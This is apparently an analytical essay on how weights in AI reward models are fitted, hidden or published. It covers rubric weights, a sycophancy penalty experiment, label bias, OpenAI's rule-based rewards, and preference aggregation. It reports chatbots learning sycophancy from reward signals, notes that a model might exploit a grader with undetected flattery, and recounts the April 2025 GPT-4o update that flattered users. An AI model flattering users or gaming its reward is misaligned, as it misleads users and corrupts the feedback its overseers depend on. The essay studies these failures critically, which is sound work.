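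This argument is sound for ratings that are unrelated to people's choices, but ratings with high entropy can still predict those choices. The full proof in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simply assumes that evenly spread ratings amount to random guessing. Suppose the preferred responses in four pairs get ratings of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the rejected ones get 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. All eight ratings are different, so the entropy is as high as it can be for eight responses. Yet the preferred response has the higher rating in every pair, so a fit would give this criterion a large weight.

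The formula has the opposite problem when every response gets the same rating on a criterion. That criterion has zero entropy, so it gets the largest weight, although it can't affect any ranking. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely with a capable grader. The formula also penalizes high entropy much less than the theorem does. If a grader uses 11 possible ratings equally often, the entropy is 2.4, and the criterion still gets 30% of the weight of one with zero entropy. So the evidence for ENCORE is the correlation and the test results, and the theorem adds little.

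The correlation may arise partly because some criteria don't apply to every response. The criterion with the most spread-out ratings seems to be that a response should condemn violence. A good soup recipe doesn't condemn violence, and a grader could reasonably give it 0, 0.5 or 1 on that criterion. Such ratings would be spread out and predict little, even if everyone agreed that a response to a violent request should condemn violence.

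Entropy here measures how much one AI grader's ratings vary across many responses. People disagree when they judge the same response differently, and entropy and disagreement don't determine each other. In the two-group example, the grader is certain whether a response contains a warning. If most responses don't contain one, the entropy is low and ENCORE would give the proposition a high weight, even though the groups are sharply divided about it. Li and colleagues suggest that people are "more decisive and consistent" than AI graders, but their data can't show this, because people chose between responses and didn't rate them on the criteria.

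The proof applies to contested features, whatever their entropy. If two groups disagree about warnings and group A supplies 57% of the comparisons, the groups' effects on the weight mostly cancel, and it stays near zero. The weight would be the same if nobody cared about warnings or if the grader guessed at random. To distinguish these cases, a developer has to record who made each comparison and fit the groups separately.

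## What fitted weights pick up from their labels

Raters who agree with one another can still share a habit that nobody wants in a chatbot, such as a preference for flattering feedback. Their rankings or choices are the labels used to fit the weights, and the fit can reproduce a habit in those labels only through its features. If a feature measures flattery, the optimiser gives it a positive weight, which a developer can find and change. If no feature does, the habit can enter only through features that tend to accompany flattery, such as a warm tone. Gaebler and colleagues tested both cases with their rubric from Claude's constitution.

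### From a constitution to 89 weights

The language model Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into the 329 items. Each item has a definition of one behaviour, a scoring scale, notes for the grader and the passage it comes from. A higher score always means more of the behaviour, so the sign of a weight shows whether the behaviour raises or lowers the reward. The researchers split items that mixed two behaviours. For example, they replaced an item on political balance with one item for liberal arguments and one for conservative arguments, because a single score couldn't distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

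The researchers kept 89 items for the fit: those whose scores varied enough in at least one experiment, plus any they planned to adjust by hand. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B graded and ranked the responses, and each later received the training. To produce a ranking, the model was given the full constitution and picked the response that best followed it, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each model produced 800 rankings, 200 each for political questions, harmful requests, feedback on a piece of writing, and job recommendations.

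The researchers fitted the weights with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer rankings. At each pick, the chance that response $y$ comes next from the remaining set $S$ is

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(y')}}$$

where $r$ is the weighted sum of the item scores. With two responses left, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The sum doesn't include a base reward model, so these weights, unlike OpenAI's, don't have to correct another model's scores.

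The researchers tested a reward by using it to pick the best response from a fixed pool for each of about 1,000 to 2,000 new prompts, then training the chatbot to imitate those picks. This is simpler than reinforcement learning, which would let the chatbot discover new ways to score well.

In these conditions, changing a weight had the expected effect. When the researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, all three chatbots gave more conservative answers, even on topics left out of training, such as abortion and guns. Raising the weights on four helpfulness items made the chatbots more harmful because they helped more with harmful requests. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness.

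### How sycophancy got a positive weight

Sycophancy means changing a judgment to suit what the user wants to hear. The first version of the sycophancy item looked for signs such as praise, but praise can be deserved. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the same model, and compares the two answers. If the chatbot rates a poem 5 out of 5 when the user says they love it, but 3 when that opinion is removed, the first rating is sycophantic. A companion item, "performative independence", covers shifts away from what the user wants to hear.

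The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, although all three ranked responses by a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues report these signs in their paper but don't include a table of the weights. Their public data include the fitted rewards.

An example with invented numbers shows how such signs can arise. Suppose many pairs of replies differ only by one level of sycophancy:

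| How often the ranking favours the more sycophantic reply | Fitted weight on sycophancy |
|---|---|
| 60% | +0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.85 |

The constitution can affect the weight only by changing which replies Gemma picks. If Gemma picks the sycophantic reply in 60% of pairs even with the constitution in its prompt, the weight is positive.

The sign alone doesn't prove that Gemma's rankings favoured sycophancy, because many of the 89 items overlap, and overlapping items can get weights with the wrong sign. Counting how often Gemma ranked the more sycophantic of two otherwise similar replies first would help check this. Either way, the reward is flawed because it favours the most sycophantic reply among those with equal scores on everything else.

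To correct this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the original reward $r_0$:

$$r' = r_0 - \beta\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{syc}} + g_{\text{ind}})$$

Here $g_{\text{syc}}$ and $g_{\text{ind}}$ are the scores for sycophancy and performative independence, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidate replies, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the original weight on sycophancy is +0.41 and $\sigma$ is 1.5, a $\beta$ of 1 changes that weight to −1.09.

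The researchers then had each chatbot rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the average difference between the two ratings for all three chatbots. It also worked on written arguments, although the training covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Stronger penalties made the difference smaller than in the existing chatbots the researchers tested for comparison. Some difference remained, partly because a grader sometimes gives a sycophantic reply a low sycophancy score, which no penalty can correct.

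The penalty also helped Qwen and GPT-OSS, whose fitted weights were not positive. This shows that a developer can reduce sycophancy by changing a weight, but not that the positive weight would have made Gemma more sycophantic. The pools may also have made the task easier, since they contained only five replies per prompt, one for each possible rating. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot might find forms of flattery that the grader doesn't detect.

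### What sign constraints do

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. They left only the two political items unconstrained. A person or a language model has to decide which behaviours are desirable, so this method combines a stated sign with a fitted size.

The constrained version gave qualitatively similar results. On harmful requests, its rankings agreed with those of neural reward models nearly as well as the unconstrained version's did. The constraints therefore seem to do little harm here, though agreement with neural reward models isn't always good, since those models may reward sycophancy too.

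If fitting to Gemma's rankings would give sycophancy a positive weight, a sign constraint will usually leave the weight at zero, the closest value allowed. The reward then ignores sycophancy, and a developer who wants to discourage it still has to add a penalty. The optimiser may also reward sycophancy indirectly, through another item. If sycophantic replies tend to be encouraging, for instance, it can raise the weight on encouragement, which the constraint allows because encouragement is desirable.

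### A bias that no item could express

For the opposite case, the researchers added gender bias to the labels. A chatbot had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one in an occupation where at least 90% of US workers are women and one where at most 10% are. Each description of a person appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The base models' preferences matched the gender stereotype in 52% to 58% of cases. The researchers then flipped a growing share of the preferences that didn't match, until every preference fit the stereotype.

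They refitted the rubric weights to these labels and also trained five neural reward models on them. When a neural reward model picked the training responses, the resulting chatbot made many more stereotypical recommendations as the bias in the labels increased. With the rubric-based reward, the share of such recommendations changed little, with or without sign constraints. The difference also appeared in a task the training didn't cover, where the chatbots recommended films to a friend with a man's or a woman's name.

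The rubric does have an item on discrimination, but it measures how much the recommendation changes when the grader removes the person's gender from the prompt, not which gender benefits. Suppose the chatbot recommends a job as a dental hygienist when it doesn't know the person's gender, and the alternative is a job as an electrician. On the item's scale, a different recommendation scores 3:

| Name in the prompt | Job that fits the stereotype | Discrimination score for that job | Discrimination score for the other job |
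|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's | Dental hygienist | 0 | 3 |
| Man's | Electrician | 3 | 0 |

Labels that follow the stereotype favour the lower score in the first row and the higher score in the second. Their effects on the weight cancel out, so the optimiser can't use this item to reward stereotypes. A neural reward model can still reward them because it processes the names and jobs directly.

Other items could still act as proxies for the stereotype. For instance, a grader that associates women with caring jobs might decide that the hygienist recommendation pays more attention to the user's situation when the name is a woman's. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that bias can enter through correlated items, but this had little effect in this experiment.

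The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, however. The researchers trained the neural reward models only on 400 biased job preferences, but fitted the rubric weights to 200 of these preferences and 600 unchanged rankings on other subjects. Most of those rankings contain several picks, so the job preferences account for about 200 of 3,200 picks, or 6%. If an item could stand in for gender but also mattered for other subjects, the unchanged rankings would have kept its weight from moving far. Fitting the rubric to the job preferences alone would have been a stricter test.

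### Legitimate features can stand in for a bias

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied the same problem with 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then added an average of $b$ points for men and subtracted the same average for women, with $b$ between 0 and 2.5. They fitted one model to about 1,000 features, mostly numbers with no individual meaning that a language model computes from text. They fitted another to 396 measures they developed with the admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters.

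To measure bias, they edited each application to suggest a man or a woman, for example by changing the name and pronouns, and compared the predicted scores. For the model with text features, the average advantage of the male version was about

$$-0.67 + 2b \times 0.912$$

The 0.912 is how much the edits changed the probability, estimated from the features, that the applicant was a man. The more clearly the features reveal gender, the more of the labels' bias the model reproduces. With $b = 2.5$, the male version of the same application would score about 3.9 points higher.

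Even without names and other signs of gender, a model could tell a random man's application from a random woman's 81.2% of the time, compared with 99.6% before these were removed. Guessing would give 50%.

With the 396 measures, the advantage was close to zero for every $b$. This is almost guaranteed, since changing an applicant's name doesn't change their calculus grade. A more informative comparison is which applicants would get in if the program admitted the top 20%. The share of women among them fell to almost zero at $b = 2.5$ with the text features, but stayed fairly stable with the 396 measures. The applicants admitted with the 396 measures also had higher original scores.

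The text features predicted the biased scores better than the 396 measures did, but the measures predicted the original scores better. A neural reward model that predicts raters' choices more accurately may likewise do so partly because it has learned their biases.

Isley and colleagues warn that biased labels can still distort the weights on legitimate measures, and give public service as an example. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men have done public service. With $b = 2.5$, the bias averages −0.5 points for applicants who have done public service, most of whom are women, and +0.5 for the others. If public service is the only feature, its fitted weight is therefore one point too low. If the correct weight is one point, the fitted weight is zero, even though the model has no information about gender.

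Fitting weights to labels can reintroduce a bias from those labels only to the extent that the rubric's features measure the bias or correlate with it. A developer can tell by reading the rubric whether any item measures the bias directly, but correlated features are harder to find because the correlations depend on the data.

### Weights fitted to people's choices

In the experiments on sycophancy and job recommendations, the labels came from language models. Two other projects fitted weights directly to people's choices and published at least some of those weights. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023), the earlier of the two, used 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, one of conversations with an AI assistant and one of questions from an online forum. A language model scored each response on 13 features, such as factuality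 and readability, and the researchers added the response's length as a 14th. They fitted the 14 weights with logistic regression, which here uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same chatbot wrote both answers in each pair, but it had access to the person's memory profile for only one of them. The final fit used 12 features and 291 pairs in which the person clearly preferred one answer.

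The largest published weights are below. Those from Go and colleagues come from the conversation data, for which they tried two graders:

| Fit | Largest weights |
|---|---|
| Go and colleagues, GPT-3.5 as grader | Helpfulness 0.246, enough detail 0.235, factuality 0.187 |
| Go and colleagues, Flan-T5 as grader | Failure to consider context 0.420, enough detail 0.244, factuality 0.227 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | More headings 0.646, greater length 0.571, relevance of memories 0.386, justified personal assumptions 0.323, unwarranted personal assumptions −0.201 |

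Both projects standardised the features first, so each weight is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. In the last row, for instance, increasing the number of headings by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that a person prefers the answer by $e^{0.646}$, or 1.9.

Probably nobody would list headings and length as the two most important qualities of a personal answer. They ranked highest in the fit because the researchers included features for them and people's choices tracked them. People may not value length for its own sake, since longer answers often contain more useful information, and the researchers say the two are hard to separate. They didn't train a chatbot on these weights, but one trained on them could raise its reward just by adding headings.

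The fitted weights improved predictions. The fitted model correctly predicted the choices of people outside its training data 72.8% of the time. A language model given the criteria but no fitted weights was right 59.6% of the time, and always choosing the answer without memories would have been right 55.0% of the time. All the weights were fitted to the pooled choices of people who may have wanted different things.

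The two rows from Go and colleagues come from the same labels, but the largest weight is on a different feature in each. Higher scores on the "failure to consider context" feature seem to mean that the response did consider the context. In the paper's examples, a correct answer about the Mona Lisa scores 2.588 on this feature and a false one scores −0.239. The feature's positive weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people liked such failures, and readers need to know the scale before they can interpret the sign.

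Another problem with the large weight on helpfulness is that a grader might find flattering answers more helpful. The reward would then favor flattery through a feature that sounds harmless. This is less likely with narrow items.

With so few weights, the fits were stable. Go and colleagues fitted the weights twice, on separate halves of the data, and the two versions' scores agreed much more closely than those of two neural reward models. They then used each reward to pick the best of 16 responses. On the conversation data, with GPT-3.5 as the grader, the fitted reward's pick beat a random response from the same set 81% of the time, compared with 59% for a neural reward model's pick. A language model, Claude 2, judged these comparisons, so the figures don't directly measure what people would prefer.

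### Criteria drawn from the labels

People who write a rubric can leave a bias out by not writing an item for it. This works less well if the criteria come from the labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model proposed the criteria after seeing examples of which answers people had chosen, so any pattern in those choices, good or bad, can become a criterion.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, used a similar approach on a larger scale. They started with about 37,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public set of people's preferences, and asked a language model which criteria distinguish the better response from the worse one. This produced a shared bank of criteria. The lead of response $a$ over response $b$ is

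$$F(x,a,b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x,a,b)$$

where $z_i$ is a judge's verdict on criterion $i$, $w_i$ is the criterion's overall weight, and $\alpha_i(x)$ depends on the prompt and is zero for most criteria. The optimiser fits both $w_i$ and $\alpha_i$. Even a reader who knows $w_i$ therefore doesn't know how much a criterion counts for a particular request.

Some of the labels come from how a response was meant to turn out rather than from a person's judgment. When the fitted reward got a comparison wrong or nearly wrong, a language model wrote a new response that was supposed to be plausible but worse than the preferred one. The researchers then added the pair to the data, with the preferred response ranked higher. OpenAI's synthetic comparisons get their rankings the same way.

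On RubricBench, a test of response pairs that are hard to tell apart, the method picked the right response 82.8% of the time. The same judge scored 83.1% with criteria that people had written for each prompt and 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself. The method trailed the human criteria most on safety, where it scored 83.8% against 92.5%.

Sun and colleagues don't allow negative overall weights, so the optimiser can't reverse a criterion. But this protects against a bias only if the criterion rewards the right behaviour. If people in the dataset often chose flattering responses, the language model could propose "affirms the user's opinion" as a criterion, and a positive weight on it would satisfy the constraint. In the constitution rubric, by contrast, sycophancy counts as undesirable regardless of the labels.

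OpenAI's method ARGO goes further and produces a whole written rubric from a neural reward model. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write rubrics and rewarded it when a judge using the rubric gave nearly the same preference probabilities as the reward model. They did this for two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

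The ordinary users' rubric favoured an "affirmative, confident tone confirming the user's hint or perspective", which the researchers describe as mild sycophancy. It also scored concrete results highly, even those with minor inaccuracies. The experts' rubric put more emphasis on accuracy and direct answers. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so not all of the difference comes from their preferences.

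ARGO doesn't fit a weight to each criterion, but partway through training the language model wrote its own weights into the rubrics for the experts' reward model, such as 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for tone. Later rubrics, which dropped most of these weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, matched the reward model better. The best rubrics therefore describe what the reward model scores highly without specifying how much each criterion counts.

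The labels also reflect people's choices only indirectly, because ARGO imitates a reward model that learned from those choices. For the ordinary users, rubrics reached about 76% accuracy when ARGO trained on the reward model's preferences and about 64% when it trained on the raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in the choices. That is plausible, but smoothing could also remove minority preferences, and their main experiments measure accuracy as agreement with the reward model, not with people.

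The researchers also say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from such a rubric would reliably remove the preference from a chatbot trained on it. The sycophancy penalty that Gaebler and colleagues tested six months later is encouraging, but they had a separate score for sycophancy and could change its weight directly. In an ARGO rubric without weights, the judge might keep favouring responses that confirm the user's view even after the sentence about confirming it is deleted, because those responses could still do better on other criteria, such as matching the user's tone.

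## Whether the weighting is hidden, and from whom

A critic could object that a rule-based reward looks like a written specification but works partly as an unannounced vote. The objection has four premises:

1. The written rules leave some trade-offs open.
2. An optimiser closes them when it fits the weights.
3. The optimiser does this by following several people's judgments.
4. Nothing published explains how the developer combined those judgments.

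If all four hold for the same reward, it merges people's preferences where nobody outside can see it happen. The table tests them on three kinds of reward:

| Premise | OpenAI's scheme | Rubric by Gaebler and colleagues | Weights fitted to many people's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules leave trade-offs open | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The fit closes them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The fit follows several people's judgments | No, it follows written rules | No, each fit follows one language model | Yes |
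| The method of combining them is unpublished | Doesn't apply to the fit | Doesn't apply to the fit | Depends on what a reader needs to know |

### Where the objection fails and where it holds

OpenAI's rules leave less open than the critic might expect. They rank whole combinations of propositions, so the rules alone establish that malware is worse than scolding. But in the example that Mu and colleagues give, two faulty refusals tie for second place. One might scold the user while the other wanders off the subject. The data contain no comparison between the two, so the weights fitted to the other comparisons also determine which fault is penalized more. A chatbot that can't quite produce an ideal refusal will then learn to prefer the fault with the smaller penalty, although no rule ranks it as less serious.

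The objection fails for OpenAI because the optimiser follows rankings produced by written rules. People's judgments enter by other routes, mainly the policies and the base reward model, and a critic could raise the objection against those instead. For instance, Mu and colleagues say little about the raters behind the base reward model, beyond noting that a person ranked the responses in each comparison purely by helpfulness and that the procedure resembled one in an earlier OpenAI paper. The lack of detail is a fair complaint, but it applies to ordinary reward models too and would be just as strong without the rule-based part of the reward.

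The constitution rubric does leave trade-offs open. Gaebler and colleagues say that even detailed instructions usually leave "considerable latitude" in how to balance competing considerations. But each set of weights is fitted to the rankings of a single language model, so the fit doesn't have to resolve disagreement between people. The researchers also published nearly everything: the prompts and responses, the graders' reasons, the rankings, the fitted rewards, and the 445 sets of added parameters that turn the base models into the trained chatbots. They note that anyone refitting the weights for GPT-OSS will use 793 rankings instead of 800, because seven include a response with incomplete grades. Outsiders can't learn from this release why Gemma ranked the responses as it did. That depends on how Gemma's developer trained it, possibly on many people's judgments.

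The objection is much stronger against weights fitted to people's pooled choices, such as those published by Go and colleagues and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The first three premises hold for these weights. The fourth is harder to assess, because both projects name their statistical method, which in a pooled fit is the rule for combining people's choices. But a reader also needs to know who made which comparisons, because two opposed groups can produce the same weight as raters who all share a mild preference, as in the earlier example of warnings. The fourth premise would fail for CoVal, because OpenAI released both the formula and the individual ratings.

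Developers can also pool people's preferences without treating it as a decision about whose preferences count. Li and colleagues, in their work on entropy, merged two public sets of human preferences and describe this as preparing the data. The correlation between a criterion's entropy and its accuracy was −0.84 in one set and −0.96 in the other, although with only ten criteria the difference could be chance. A different mix would probably have given slightly different weights.

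### The case for calling fitted weights open

OpenAI's method uses 61 weights across the three response types. They would fit on one page, listed beside the names of their propositions and classes. The neural reward models that Gaebler and colleagues used for comparison have up to 27 billion parameters, none with an informative name.

Anyone with the 61 weights and the grader's probabilities could work out why one refusal scored above another by multiplying and adding. The developer could also change a single weight without collecting new comparisons. Gaebler and colleagues found the positive weight on sycophancy because their rubric had an item for it. OpenAI needed an indirect method, ARGO, to find similar preferences in neural reward models, and its rubrics only approximate those models.

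Li and colleagues criticise how OpenAI weights its rules, but they agree that a single layer of linear weights is easier to interpret than a neural network that combines the scores for separate criteria.

The fitting procedure is also open, so a developer who doubts a weight can remove a rule, refit and see whether the weight moves. Testing one rater's influence on a neural reward model in this way requires training the model again. The weights are therefore not hidden in the sense of being impossible to inspect.

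### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI hasn't published the fitted weights. None of the 16 tables in the paper by Mu and colleagues lists any of them, although one gives the accuracy of graders of four sizes on every proposition. The paper's histograms show how far the total reward separates ideal refusals from faulty and unsafe responses, but not how much any one proposition contributed to that separation.

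The code repository doesn't seem to include the missing weights, as OpenAI's list of its contents has no file of fitted weights. One notebook shows how to fit weights to the sample data, but those weights may differ from the ones used to train the chatbots in the paper. OpenAI's plain-language summary gives no values either.

The researchers may have left out their weights because the weights belong to an example policy and a particular base model, and readers could easily misinterpret them without both. This is a weaker excuse for the rewards OpenAI uses in its products, where the weights affect what users get. None of these publications gives weights for any product.

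Suppose OpenAI published a table showing a weight of −2 on judgmental language. Readers couldn't tell from the number whether the optimiser had fitted it to rankings from written rules, a language model, one physician or a thousand raters. The weight would also include a correction for whatever the base model had learned from its own raters, so readers couldn't attribute all of it to the rules. To trace a weight to its source, they would need the comparisons, a record of who or what ranked them, and the base model's scores. OpenAI could provide these fairly easily for its method, since the comparisons are synthetic and contain no information about individual raters.

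### How specialists misread the weights

Two papers by researchers who work on weighted criteria describe OpenAI's weights incorrectly, or at least misleadingly. OpenAI's method fits the weights so that they differ between features, and the fit tends to reduce the influence of features that the grader judges badly. Yet Li and colleagues twice cite the OpenAI paper, by Mu and colleagues, as an example of "uniform weighting", and object that such methods ignore differences in importance and reliability among rules.

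Gaebler and colleagues list rule-based rewards among methods whose items are "aggregated with hand-set weights", though that description might apply only to the last method in the list. They then say that when earlier work weights rubric items, it either sets the weights by hand or estimates them from preferences over a small fixed set of attributes, and they cite other papers for both kinds. Weights fitted to rankings that come from written rules don't clearly fit either category.

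Gaebler and colleagues knew of OpenAI's paper, since they cite it for the technique of instructing a model to write responses with specified faults, which they also used. OpenAI disclosed that the weights were fitted. The paper's main text calls them "learnable parameters", and the summary for the general public says they are "learned from a small dataset".

The confusion may arise because the only numerical weights in the paper are five class weights set by hand. The appendix introduces them with "Instead of fixed weights, we test hand set weights", where "fixed" is apparently a mistake for "fitted". A reader who looks for the paper's weights will find these five numbers and may assume they are the method's weights.

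Two examples can't show how common the mistake is, but a reader who thinks the weights are equal won't ask where they came from, and one who thinks someone set them by hand will ask the wrong person to justify them.

### Users, outside researchers and the developer

Whether the weighting is hidden also depends on who is looking. A chatbot's users see only its replies. If it refuses a harmless request, they can't tell whether a rule called for the refusal, a grader misread similar replies during training, or a weight was too small to prevent it. Publishing 61 numbers would help few users directly. Telling them when and how the chatbot's behaviour is about to change would probably help more.

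Outside researchers can see much of the method but almost none of its results. They can read the example policy, test the graders' instructions on the Gold set, and run the fitting code. They can't check whether the reward in OpenAI's experiments penalised a chatbot for asking clarifying questions, a trait that no rule ranks for harmless requests. They also depend on the OpenAI teams that write the rules to explain why one response ranks above another.

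The developer can print the weights at any time, because the fitting code returns each one with the name of its feature. To check a fitted reward, Mu and colleagues look at the distribution of rewards and count how often a worse response beats the ideal one. If there are too many errors, they may add features or try a different formula. But the procedure they describe doesn't include reading the individual weights, so a weight with a surprising sign could go unnoticed as long as the reward ranked the test responses correctly.

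Even a developer who has read every weight may not know what a chatbot will learn from them, because that also depends on which responses the chatbot tries during training and on everything else that contributes to the total reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with a different kind of weighting. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

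OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that these signals and "their relative weighting" shape the resulting behaviour. It discusses reward signals in general and doesn't mention rule-based rewards or weights on propositions, so it isn't evidence that a fitted weight went wrong.

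The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company doesn't describe anyone deciding to turn that signal down. An example with invented numbers shows how it can happen anyway:

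| Reply | Primary signal | User feedback | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The primary signal keeps its weight of 1 and still scores the candid reply higher by the same margin. The new signal, also with a weight of 1, scores the flattering reply higher by a larger margin, so the flattering reply now ranks above the candid one. A developer who checked only whether the primary signal's weight had changed would find no change.

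OpenAI tests many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and each change had looked beneficial alone. The combined model also did well in most offline tests and in a small trial with users. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal rewarded. If users tend to like flattery, a chatbot that has learned to flatter them will look like an improvement in these trials.

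Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the company's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the other results were good. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the chatbot's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

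The weighting was therefore hidden from OpenAI and from users in different ways. OpenAI knew which signals it had added but hadn't understood their combined effect. Users didn't know there was anything to look for, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't proactively announce it. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its list of planned improvements doesn't include publishing the reward signals or their weights.

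## Ways to combine people's weights openly

A developer who collects comparisons from many people can record who made each one, fit separate weights for each person or group instead of pooling the comparisons, and then merge the weights by a published rule, as OpenAI did with the stated ratings in CoVal. The separate weights show where people disagree.

### One disagreement under five rules

In the earlier example, group A makes up 70% of the raters and mostly likes warnings, while group B mostly dislikes them. Fitting each group separately gives a weight on warnings of +1.39 for A and −2.20 for B. The table shows several ways to merge these weights, with the pooled fit for comparison. The last column shows how often a chatbot would add a warning after ideal training, if it did so half the time before training and β is 1.

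| Rule | Weight on warnings | Replies with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Take the median person's weight | +1.39 | 80% |
| Pool all comparisons | +0.36 | 59% |
| Average over people | +0.31 | 58% |
| Leave neither group worse off than a coin toss would | 0 | 50% |
| Average over groups, counting each equally | −0.41 | 40% |

The median person belongs to group A as long as that group is a majority, so group B's weights have no effect on the median. The coin-toss rule is one of several welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose. With a single contested feature, any weight other than zero leaves one group worse off than random choice would.

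Data cannot show which way of combining weights is right. A developer who takes the median chooses to let the majority get its way, while one who counts groups equally chooses to give a small group as much say as a large one. If the developer publishes the rule, other people can see that choice and object to it.

Pooling is also a decision of this kind. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled comparisons has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a random rater for each request and following that rater's choice, as long as the mix of requests is the same. In the example, a random rater prefers the warning 59% of the time, which matches the table. Whoever recruits the raters therefore sets each group's influence, usually without saying so.

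### Self-driving cars, food donations and kidneys

Researchers fitted separate weights for each person before anyone used rubrics to train chatbots. The Moral Machine is a website that shows people a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 choices made on the site by 1,303,778 people. They fitted a weighted sum of 23 features, such as the number of children or whether pedestrians were crossing legally, to each person's choices, then averaged the weights across people.

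To check how much the averaging lost, Noothigattu and colleagues compared its choices with a Borda vote based on a sample of the individual models. The two methods agreed on 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. The choice of rule therefore rarely mattered here, but both rules start from the same fitted models, and neither figure shows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen. The paper also proves that the option with the highest averaged score is a winner under all the common voting rules. This offers limited reassurance, because the averaging merges everyone into one set of weights before any vote takes place.

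*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that averaging can also give a minority less than its share, even when the two groups' weights have the same overall size. If 70% of people care only about warnings and 30% only about detail, and responses differ evenly in all directions, the averaged weights settle 26% of the disputes between the groups in the minority's favour. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow, the arrows in this example are 90 degrees apart. When they are 150 degrees apart, so that the groups want nearly opposite things, the minority's share falls to 13%.

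412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, used a vote instead of an average to match surplus food from shops and canteens with organisations that distribute it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how 23 donors, volunteers, staff and members of recipient organisations helped to design the matching algorithm. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time and poverty rate, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. Fifteen participants also wrote down their own scores for the factors, which gave them a second model. After seeing how both models worked, ten of the fifteen chose the fitted model and five chose the one based on their stated scores.

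For the 14 people with published results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of new choices and the stated models 78%. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his stated model even though it matched 76% of his choices and the fitted one matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda vote combines the rankings. All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role, and the average of their proposals gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15 votes out of 100. The people who eat the food had no votes, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them. Readers can see from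 the published shares who was left out, though publishing the shares doesn't make them fair.

Kidney exchanges provide an example of pooling. In such an exchange, patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 289 people to compare every pair of eight invented patients, which gave 8,092 comparisons. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit with three yes-or-no features puts the weights at about −2.4 for being 70 instead of 30, −2.0 for having had five drinks a day instead of one a month, and −1.2 for having skin cancer in remission. (The published table seems to list the scores for this fit by patient number, next to labels in a different order, and these weights assume so. The resulting order of importance, with age first and cancer last, matches the participants'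 choices.)

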